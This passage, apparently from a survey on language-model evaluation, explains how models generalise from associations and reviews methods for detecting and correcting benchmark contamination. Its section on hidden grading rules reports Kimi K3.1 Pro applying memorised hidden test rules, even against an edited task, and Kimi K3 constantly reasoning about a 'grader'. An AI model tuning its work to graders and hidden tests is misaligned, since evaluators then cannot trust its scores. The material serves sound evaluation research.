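To explain the results, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens. It reads a person s and a relation r, such as "speaks", and scores every possible answer a. If attention gives the person and the relation equal weight, the score is

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).

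W is a table of numbers with a row for each answer and a column for each person and each relation. The column for "speaks" can raise the scores of all languages, but only the person's own column can raise the right language above the others.

There are two ways to set up this table. In the merged version, training adjusts each entry of W directly. In the factorised version, which real transformers use, W is the product of two matrices, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. W_V holds a list of features for each person, W_O holds a list for each answer, and the entry W(a, s) is found by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. With long enough lists, both versions can represent the same tables, but training arrives at a different table in each.

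Suppose the training text says only that Ben lives in Paris. In the merged version, only sentences about Ben change Ben's column. They raise the score of Paris and lower the scores of all languages equally, so French gains no advantage over Japanese. Huang and colleagues prove that, if all answers start out equal, this model never gives the right language a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of languages.

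In the factorised version, Ben's features can resemble those of other people. Anna also lives in Paris and, according to the text, speaks French, so training gives her features that match both answers. If Ben gets similar features, they will match Paris, as his training sentence requires, and also French.

Training favours this solution because it uses gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards a particular one. In the merged version, it tends towards the table with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) that still separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. In the factorised version, it tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of the independent patterns that make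 up the table and is small for tables that reuse a few patterns.

A simplified table shows the difference. The training text fixes three of the entries at 1 and leaves Ben's score for French, x, open:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so minimising it gives Ben a score of 0 for French. The squared nuclear norm is 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|, which is 5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 at x = 1. At x = 1 the two columns are identical, so a single pattern describes both.

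With four people like Anna and 16 like Ben, as in each group of the fine-tuning experiment, the same calculation gives x = 0.5. This matches the general result of Huang and colleagues. If the text gives both attributes for m₁ people in each group and only the first attribute for m₂ people, then for those m₂ people

score of the expected answer − score of any other answer ≥ min(√(m₁/m₂), 1).

The right-hand side is above zero once one person in each group has both attributes, which would explain why so few examples are enough. It also contains no term for causation, so replacing "speaks French" with "programs in Java" doesn't change the calculation.

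Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups, with both attributes given for one person per group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised version gave the right answers for the other 60 people.

Real language models have many layers, and the proof for the factorised version assumes fixed attention. It also leaves out the order of training, which can matter. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that, in another simplified transformer, an attribute carries over from one entity to another if the model first learns what the two have in common and then learns the attribute. If the model learns these in the reverse order, it can fit all the training data and still not make the inference. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in real models, where out-of-context reasoning failed when all the consequences came before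 the facts in the training data.

### Right class, wrong answer

An association can also mislead a model when the cue is in the prompt. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence before a factual question in *Stochastic Chameleons*. Asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, Llama-3 8B answered "French". When the question followed a sentence saying that Honda produces the Honda Civic, it answered "Japanese". The model still gave a language, as the question required, but it chose Japanese because of Honda's association with Japan. Cheng and colleagues call this class-based misgeneralisation.

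The tests covered Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Mistral (7B) and Pythia (6.9B and 12B), all base models without later training to follow instructions. The questions covered 39 types of relation, each with 3,900 different irrelevant sentences. The added sentence changed 38.3% of the answers from Llama-3 8B, but accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, partly because many of the answers were already wrong. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the effect.

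To see whether the changes followed a pattern, Cheng and colleagues examined 500 answers that ranked in a model's top three with the irrelevant sentence but outside its top ten without it. Of these, 71% combined the right class with a recognisable feature of the irrelevant sentence. The 71% applies only to answers that the sentence had strongly promoted, many of which were not the model's first choice.

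Inside the models, the general class tended to emerge before the specific answer. In Llama-3 8B, the middle layers pointed to the word "languages", and later layers pointed to "English" or "Japanese". Cheng and colleagues also found two competing pathways through the network (circuits), one carrying information from the question and the other from the irrelevant sentence. Both are active whichever answer the model gives, and the stronger one determines the output.

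They then took 1,000 cases where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer and blocked attention to that sentence in just two layers, 17 and 24. This switched 465 of the answers to ones based on the question. This is good evidence that the pathway helps cause the errors, although more than half of the answers did not switch, and an answer based on the question can still be wrong.

### Testing related and unrelated pairs

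An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can turn the design of Huang and colleagues into a check:

1. Invent the people, so that the model cannot have stored anything about them.
2. Choose a related pair of attributes, such as city and language, and an unrelated pair, such as country and programming language. Match the values of the unrelated pair at random.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each pair. Give the first attribute for everyone and the second for a few people in each group.
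4. Fine-tune a control copy on the unrelated pair after shuffling the second attribute, so that it no longer goes with the first.
5. Ask each copy for the second attribute of the remaining people, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

Suppose the results for 80 people and five possible answers are as follows. For the control copy, the "expected" answer is the one the unshuffled data would suggest.

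| Training data | Expected answer | Another answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related pair | 74 | 2 | 4 |
| Unrelated pair | 48 | 12 | 20 |
| Unrelated pair, shuffled | 13 | 47 | 20 |

The control copy gave 60 answers, about 12 of which would match by chance. The association raised the number of matches from 13 to 48, so the model extended it to new people. It did not make the model answer more often, since both copies gave 60 answers that they had no good reason to give. The association only made those answers fit a pattern, which may make them look more like knowledge.

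The 80 answers all depend on the same five pairings, so they are not independent evidence. The evaluator should repeat the test with new random pairings and fix the learning rate beforehand, because choosing the rate that gives the most matches shows that such a result is possible without showing that it is typical.

The model already learned during pre-training that Parisians speak French, which gives the related pair an advantage. The gap between 74 and 48 therefore does not show that the model can distinguish causes from coincidences. Inventing the cities and languages as well would remove this advantage.

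A low score for the unrelated pair is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to learn the association. Mehri and Schütze provide evidence that such learning depends on how the model stores information. They gave groups of real things arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe, and fine-tuned models on some of the places without mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give it for Munich. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model) with how well a simple linear classifier could read the original grouping from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation with how well the model could recall the grouping was weaker, at 0.63 to 0.74, which suggests that a model can recall a fact without being able to generalise from it.

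Even when two facts are related, a model that has learned to link them can make false inferences. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, taught a small Llama model that people lived in particular cities and then asked it for their countries. It gave the right country in 53.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% by chance. But when it learned that someone lived in Indianapolis, it placed them in India, apparently because the names look alike. The success rate was only 4.3% for inferring a company from its chief executive, although that connection is just as real.

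The check measures a tendency of a fine-tuned copy, so it cannot show whether a particular answer from the original model came from an association, stored knowledge or a guess. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model can use a rougher test, based on the design of Cheng and colleagues. The evaluator asks a question on its own, then repeats it after an irrelevant sentence about Honda, Volvo or Fiat. If the answer changes to Japanese, Swedish or Italian to match, it comes from the added sentence.

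### Larger models and pre-training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest extended arbitrary labels in much the same way as the others. But the labels followed real groupings, so they differ somewhat from a chance link between countries and programming languages.

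Cheng and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so the associations they found must come from pre-training. Model size made little difference to how often the irrelevant sentence supplied the top answer, which happened in about 24% of cases for Llama-3 70B and 25% for the 8B model. Peng and colleagues found that links between cities and countries became more accurate as Llama-3 models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, while links between chief executives and companies did not. They also found that pre-trained models only weakly connect gender with most other attributes. Ordinary text contains many exceptions to any such link, but Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained none.

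In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on profiles of invented people, controlling how often a surname determined attributes such as birthplace. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the association grew stronger, the models abstained less often, and the larger models did no better. Methods for detecting hallucinations also became less accurate, including those that use internal signals of familiarity.

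For current large models, the evidence is less direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 factual questions and found that both were more confident and consistent when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. But names often appear together because they really are connected, so this result does not isolate the effect of misleading associations. None of these studies planted an unrelated pair in a large model's pre-training data, and it remains uncertain how often such a model would state a coincidence in its training text as fact.

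## Checking whether test items were in the training data

To rule out contamination, an evaluator has to check whether supposedly unseen questions were in the training data. Outsiders can rarely search the training data of the largest models, so they mostly look for traces of it in a model's output. The data may contain a question alone, a question with its answer, or a reworded version of either, and no single check detects all of these.

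### Searching for the text

When the training data is open, the usual method is to cut each test question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and search the training text for the same runs. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words. A match can be a false alarm, for example if a question quotes a newspaper article and the training data contains the article but not the question. The search can also miss a question completely if the training data contains a reworded or translated version.

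Searches of training data do find serious mistakes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had used ZebraLogic as a benchmark, and have since corrected the error.

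If the training data is closed, an evaluator can search the web instead, on the assumption that the developers collected much of the same text. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects and entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search engine. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five excerpts, along with the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is six of only nine questions.

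A page on the web may never have entered the training data, and a short answer can appear in an excerpt by chance. The search can also miss many test items that were in the training data, because it covers only a few excerpts and developers train on some text that is not on the open web.

### Testing a model's familiarity with a question

An evaluator who can read the probability p that the model gives each token can check whether the test questions have unusually low loss compared with newly written questions of the same type. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the question. If the average is 1.2 nats per token for 200 test questions and 1.6 for 200 new ones, the model gives a typical token of the test questions a probability e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as high as a typical token of the new ones.

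Exposure would explain this difference, but so would plainer wording in the test questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that low loss need not mean memorisation. The method can also miss real exposure, since a question that the model saw only once may have almost the same loss as a new one. Many commercial services do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate loss.

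With only the ability to send prompts, an evaluator can show the model the first half of a test question, ask for the rest and compare the result with the original. However, the second half is often easy to guess from the first. One question in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, says that a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. Almost anyone would go on to ask how many bolts it takes in total. A match is stronger evidence that the question was in the training data if the matching text contains an odd name, an arbitrary number or a spelling mistake. A failure to match proves little, because a chatbot may paraphrase the text or solve the problem instead of completing it.

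For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can hide one wrong option and ask the model to supply its wording. The evaluator gives the model the question and the remaining options, and marks the correct one. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with their 513 MMLU questions and six models. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and matched at least half of the words in 45.8%. In a second task, the models correctly filled in one long word missing from the question 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if a model supplied the missing word or at least half of the missing option, which gave an average rate of 72.5%.

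The 72.5% figure is almost certainly too high. It was compared with random guessing, which would almost never produce the missing word, but a model can often infer a word from its context. Anyone who knows some history can fill the gap in "the French ___ of 1789". Wrong options are also partly predictable. If the visible options are "supply rises", "supply falls" and "demand rises", the fourth is probably "demand falls". The web search flagged only 13.8% of the same questions. To find out how much of the higher figure is guesswork, an evaluator would have to give the models the same tasks with newly written questions. The best evidence this method can provide is an exact match to a long, unpredictable wrong option.

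The results for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, show how unreliable such tests can be. It had the highest rate of partial matches to hidden options, 76.6%, but no exact matches, and it never supplied the exact missing word. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as "distributed" memorisation, in which the model has stored the content of the questions without their wording. An error in extracting the answer from the model's output would explain the results at least as well, because a long passage of reasoning is likely to share words with the missing option but will never match it exactly. In a separate test on 100 MMLU questions in their original wording, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the other models scored between 52.9% and 83.3%. The scoring program may often have failed to find DeepSeek-R1's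 answer. Evaluators of reasoning models should therefore separate the final answer from the reasoning and read a sample of outputs by hand.

### Letting a model continue beyond the answer

Qin and colleagues avoid giving away part of the text. Their method works on base models, which have only been pre-trained. Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a new question, and a program cuts off the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues removed the cut-off and let the model write until it reached a length limit. A base model will go on to write more questions in the same format. If these match test items that were not in the prompt, they must have come from somewhere else.

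A generated item counts as a match only if it reproduces the complete question, all of its options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Only differences in capital letters, spacing and the order of the options are allowed. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the model has to write out the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that also works does not count. The current question and the examples in the prompt are excluded. The leakage rate is the number of distinct test items matched, divided by the size of the test set.

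After answering one HumanEval task, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their solutions. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". When it was given a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched test items completely. General knowledge of programming or science could not produce such text. The order of the items also suggests that the model was trained on the test file or a copy, although this does not show that anyone included it on purpose.

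Qin and colleagues tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the nine benchmarks where at least one model had a leakage rate above 5%:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
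| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MBPP+ (MBPP with more checks) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more checks) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On the other 11 benchmarks, no rate was above 3.9%.

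The WinoGrande figures are false positives. That benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, a surgeon gets either the "easier" or the "harder" cases. A model given one sentence in the prompt can produce the other without having been trained on it, which explains why all four models have similar rates.

False negatives are harder to count. A rate of zero means only that the model did not write out any test items, and Qin and colleagues say it does not prove that the training data was clean. They limited outputs to 256 tokens for MMLU and 4,096 for GPQA-Main, so the models had much less room to reproduce MMLU items. For HumanEval, they used several prompt formats and sampled four answers to each task, which gave the models more chances to reproduce test items. The rates are therefore better for comparing models on one benchmark than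 for comparing benchmarks. The method also requires access to the base model, which developers of commercial systems seldom provide.

### Recomputing the score without the leaked items

Qin and colleagues then recomputed each model's score by marking every leaked item wrong, while leaving the number of items unchanged:

recomputed score = points earned on items with no detected leak ÷ all items.

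They call this the Anti-Hack score. They also tried a looser rule, which counts an item as leaked if the model reproduced only the question. The averages over the 20 benchmarks were as follows:

| Model | Original score | Recomputed, strict rule | Recomputed, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
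| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last under both rules, a large enough drop to be good evidence that its original average should not be taken at face value. But the calculation assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked item unaided, so 68.55 is not an estimate of what it would have scored without the leaks.

OpenBookQA shows how unrealistic this assumption can be. ERNIE's score falls from 98.60 to 14.20, but DeepSeek's model scored 95.80 on the same questions with no detected leaks. There is no reason to think ERNIE would have failed on nearly all of them. From the published figures, we can also calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the items with no detected leak by dividing the recomputed score by the share of such items. For OpenBookQA, this is 14.20 ÷ 0.146 ≈ 97%.

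| Benchmark | Original score | Recomputed score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE did far better on the leaked items than on the rest. Its 50% accuracy on the rest is close to the scores of the other three models, which range from 47.54 to 50.89. This suggests that the leaks raised its score by about nine points, whereas the recomputed score is 26 points lower than the original. The nine-point estimate is rough, since the leaked items may have been easier. On OpenBookQA, the two accuracies are almost the same. Either ERNIE could answer these questions without having seen them, or the 73 questions with no detected leak had leaked too.

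The recomputed score can also be higher than the model's real ability, because the model keeps full credit for undetected leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the reference solution for only 6.1% of the items. Its recomputed score is therefore 78.66 on HumanEval+, compared with 3.66 on HumanEval. If reproducing the question were enough to count as a leak, its HumanEval+ score would be 1.22. Qin and colleagues nevertheless describe the recomputed score as conservative.

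The false positives on WinoGrande also lower the averages. DeepSeek's score there falls from 83.98 to 73.80, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points its average loses. Leaving WinoGrande out would make DeepSeek's and Hy3's models appear even less contaminated. An evaluator who uses this method should report accuracy on leaked items and on other items separately, alongside the recomputed score.

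### Hidden grading rules

Continuation works less well on models that have learned to answer a question and stop. With these models, an evaluator can look for information that the task could not have supplied. For example, Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent receives written instructions for each task, and hidden tests check the result. If the agent treats a rule that appears only in the hidden tests as one of its instructions, the tests may have been in its training data. This method requires access to the hidden tests and a record of the agent's reasoning.

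The main case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker investigated it in a technical report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026). According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model stated hidden rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the two researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

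Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. When the models solved tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro's generated text included at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 (1.6%) for Kimi K3. The researchers then wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing the instructions it had received. This raised the figures to 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 (9.1%) for Kimi K3. In both settings, an automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule.

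The jump from 14.3% to 51.5% is further evidence that detection in reasoning models is fragile, because the result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks. Asking a model to list its instructions may draw out memorised material that does not appear during normal work, but it may also lead the model to invent plausible rules.

Some of the rules could be sensible guesses. One task asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test used. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so this match is weaker evidence that the test was in the training data than an arbitrary file name would be. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, notes that task authors routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer.

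Kimi K3 also often reasoned about how its work would be graded. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company blog post about 2,544 runs on biology tasks, describes constant references to a "grader", even where none existed. If the newer model does the same, some of its "instructions" may be guesses about the grader that happened to be right.

Guessing works much less well for arbitrary details. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined 98 graded stages of software projects in a benchmark called SWE-Milestone. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the task did not state and an agent could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. An agent that does supply such a name has probably seen it before, but it may have seen it in the original project, which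 is often public, rather than in the benchmark.

The edited task file is therefore the most informative part of the evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule that the model had inferred from the task should change when the task changes, whereas a memorised rule might not. MaxxBench, which a later section discusses, uses altered tasks on a larger scale. The comparison with Kimi K3 also suggests when the exposure happened. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the new model as having the same base as its predecessor but much more reinforcement learning. If so, the model was probably exposed to the rules during later training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a hidden rule by rewarding solutions that comply with it, so the rules need not have appeared as text, in which case a search of the training documents would not find them.

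### Rephrased and equivalent items

Text searches and continuation tests look for a question's own wording. Spiesberger and colleagues studied what they call soft contamination, where the training data contains an equivalent of the question in different words. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP task asks for a program that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The Olmo 3 data contains a function that does the same job with a different method and variable names.

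To find such pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The search had three steps:

1. A program turned each training text and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
2. For each test item, the researchers selected 100 matches from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five training data sets.
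3. One language model judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

They found duplicates for every item in MBPP and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming tasks. They found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, so soft contamination varies greatly between benchmarks.

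Ordinary filters would have missed most of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' published methods, including OpenAI's search for 13-word runs and the Olmo team's procedure. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A developer can therefore truthfully report removing test questions from the training data even though equivalent questions remain.

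Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pre-training data and their judge missed some real duplicates. But a single false match is enough to count a clean item as contaminated. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, and its errors were independent, an item with no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of at least one false match among 100 pairs. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second judge will have removed some of these errors, but the CodeForces figure could still be too high. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, so roughly 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP item.

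Whether this should count as contamination is debatable. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and any large collection of code will contain many solutions to it. A model that has learned from them can do something useful. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may reasonably want training to cover all common tasks. For an evaluator, the answer depends on the claim being tested. A high MBPP score can show that a model writes common short programs well, but it provides little evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem. The next section covers controlled experiments, which can measure how much such duplicates raise scores.

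### Recent questions with older content

Evaluators often try to avoid contamination by using a benchmark that came out after the model's training data was collected. This only works if the benchmark's content is also new. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the video processor FFmpeg and the database system SQLite. Both have been public for more than twenty years, so their original code may well have been in the training data even though the tasks were new.

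New questions do not stay new for long either. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people quickly copy benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other data sets. Restricting access does not fully prevent exposure, because a model can still learn from the outputs of another model that has seen the questions (distillation). Keeping a test entirely private is safer, but makes it harder for others to check the results.

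An evaluator therefore needs to know when the content first became available in any form and when the last stage of the model's training ended. Developers usually publish the cut-off date of the pre-training data, which is not enough. If Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, both models have the same pre-training cut-off, yet hidden rules appear far more often in the newer model's output.

A new test built from old content can still be useful. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces the company's own set of 50 similar tasks, argues that a model may have seen a program's code without being able to retrieve it from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. The argument is plausible but would need testing for each model, because ERNIE's HumanEval output shows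 that some models can almost perfectly reproduce code they have seen.

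## Estimating how much exposure raised a score

A model that saw a test question in training might have answered it correctly anyway. Baidu's ERNIE model could write out most of OpenBookQA, but DeepSeek's model scored almost as well on that benchmark with no detected leaks. To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator has to estimate how the same model would have scored without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because a model either had the question in its training data or did not.

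### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct solution is to train many models, some with the question and some without. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's definition of memorisation to text by using a score instead of the probability of a particular label. For a training item x,

counterfactual memorisation of x = expected score on x after training with x − expected score on x after training without x.

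"Expected" means averaged over random choices of the other training data and over the randomness in training itself. Here are two invented cases:

| Question | Score with the question in training | Score without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine sum | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| An obscure birthday, with five options | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

An evaluator who tests only the exposed models sees a score of 0.90 in both cases. The leak hardly raised the score on the sum, but without it the models would have scored no better than chance on the birthday.

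Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters and learned from a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models provided an estimate for every document. The score was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly.

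Documents of medium difficulty had the highest values, because the models could predict easy documents without training on them and failed to learn the hardest ones even after training on them. Near-identical articles about stock options scored only about 0.036, because a model that wasn't trained on one of them had usually been trained on others. For a leaked test question, the evaluator should therefore treat all copies as a single exposure. If the question is on 50 websites, removing one page may not change the score, even though the model learned the answer from the 50 pages together.

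### Substitutes that need only one model

Nobody can afford to train a current large model hundreds of times, so researchers have looked for cheaper measures. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into a beginning, p, and a continuation, s. They count the text as memorised if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

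The first condition means that the model readily continues p with s. The second means that s is much more likely after p than after other beginnings. P(s) is the average probability of s after random beginnings from the training data, and m and n are thresholds. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.10 after "The murder was committed by", and an average of 0.02 after random beginnings. The ratio is only 5, because "John Doe" is a common placeholder. A rare name with the same probability after that phrase but an average of 0.00001 would have a ratio of 10,000.

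On 50 passages from Wikipedia articles, the logarithm of this ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, so most of what looks like memorised text may be common phrasing.

The metric is less suitable for test answers. If a model works out that 572 + 119 = 691, it gives "691" a high probability after "572 + 119 =" and a tiny one after random text. The ratio is very large even though the model applied a rule. The metric can rule out common phrases as evidence of memorisation, but it cannot distinguish recall from inference when the answer depends on the question.

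Another approach is to change the prompt and see how far the score falls. In their study of code models, Djiré and colleagues define the memorisation advantage as

|P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|,

where x is a prompt from the training data, y is its expected output and x′ is a similar prompt that was not in the training data. In practice, they reworded instructions or renamed variables in increasingly large steps, collected three answers at each step and took the largest drop:

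sensitivity(x) = the largest value of (score at step k − score at step k + 1).

The study covered eight models and 19 data sets. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's developers had used APPS in training, which fits a memorisation explanation. But they had also used CodeContest, where the model's sensitivity was not similarly high.

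Low values are just as hard to interpret. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes that many researchers suspect of leaking into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns, but also point out that a model trained on many copies of an item could become tolerant of small changes to it. A model that fails every version of an item also gets a low value, because its score can't drop. A high value may mean only that the model's knowledge is patchy.

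### Adding a benchmark to pre-training

Researchers can avoid these ambiguities by controlling the exposure themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. This test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

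Up to 10 copies made little difference to the number of problems solved, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less, about the same as for models that had seen no copies. These small models could not do competition mathematics, so the whole gain came from memorised text.

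A hundred copies is a lot of exposure. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's.

The loss on the reference solutions responded much sooner than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For models without contamination, E was 3.594. A single copy of the test set was enough to bring almost every model below that level. This comparison relies on extrapolating from five small models, but it shows that exposure can greatly reduce the loss without producing more correct answers. An evaluator who finds unusually low loss on a test therefore still does not know how much the score has risen.

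Later training changed the effect, and so did a setting used when the model answers:

- **Fresh data.** Training for up to 16 times as long on new text reduced the loss of clean models but increased that of heavily contaminated ones, because the copies became a smaller share of the data. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) had found similar dilution in multiple-choice tests, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.
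- **Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems.** This reduced the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and increased it for those that had seen more. Most of the fine-tuned models improved on altered problems, so they were apparently learning general skills while forgetting memorised solutions. A worse test result after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of earlier contamination.
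- **Sampling temperature.** This setting, which developers or users choose when the model answers, controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

Temperature matters so much because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. But if the training data contains enough copies of a solution, the probability of each correct token rises as the model goes along, and it can reproduce even long solutions.

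### Adding test questions to fine-tuning

Exposure had a broader effect on models that could already solve some of the questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 mathematics questions from GSM8K and kept another 100 out of training. They repeated this four times for each model and calculated

effect of the leak = change in accuracy on leaked questions − change in accuracy on other questions.

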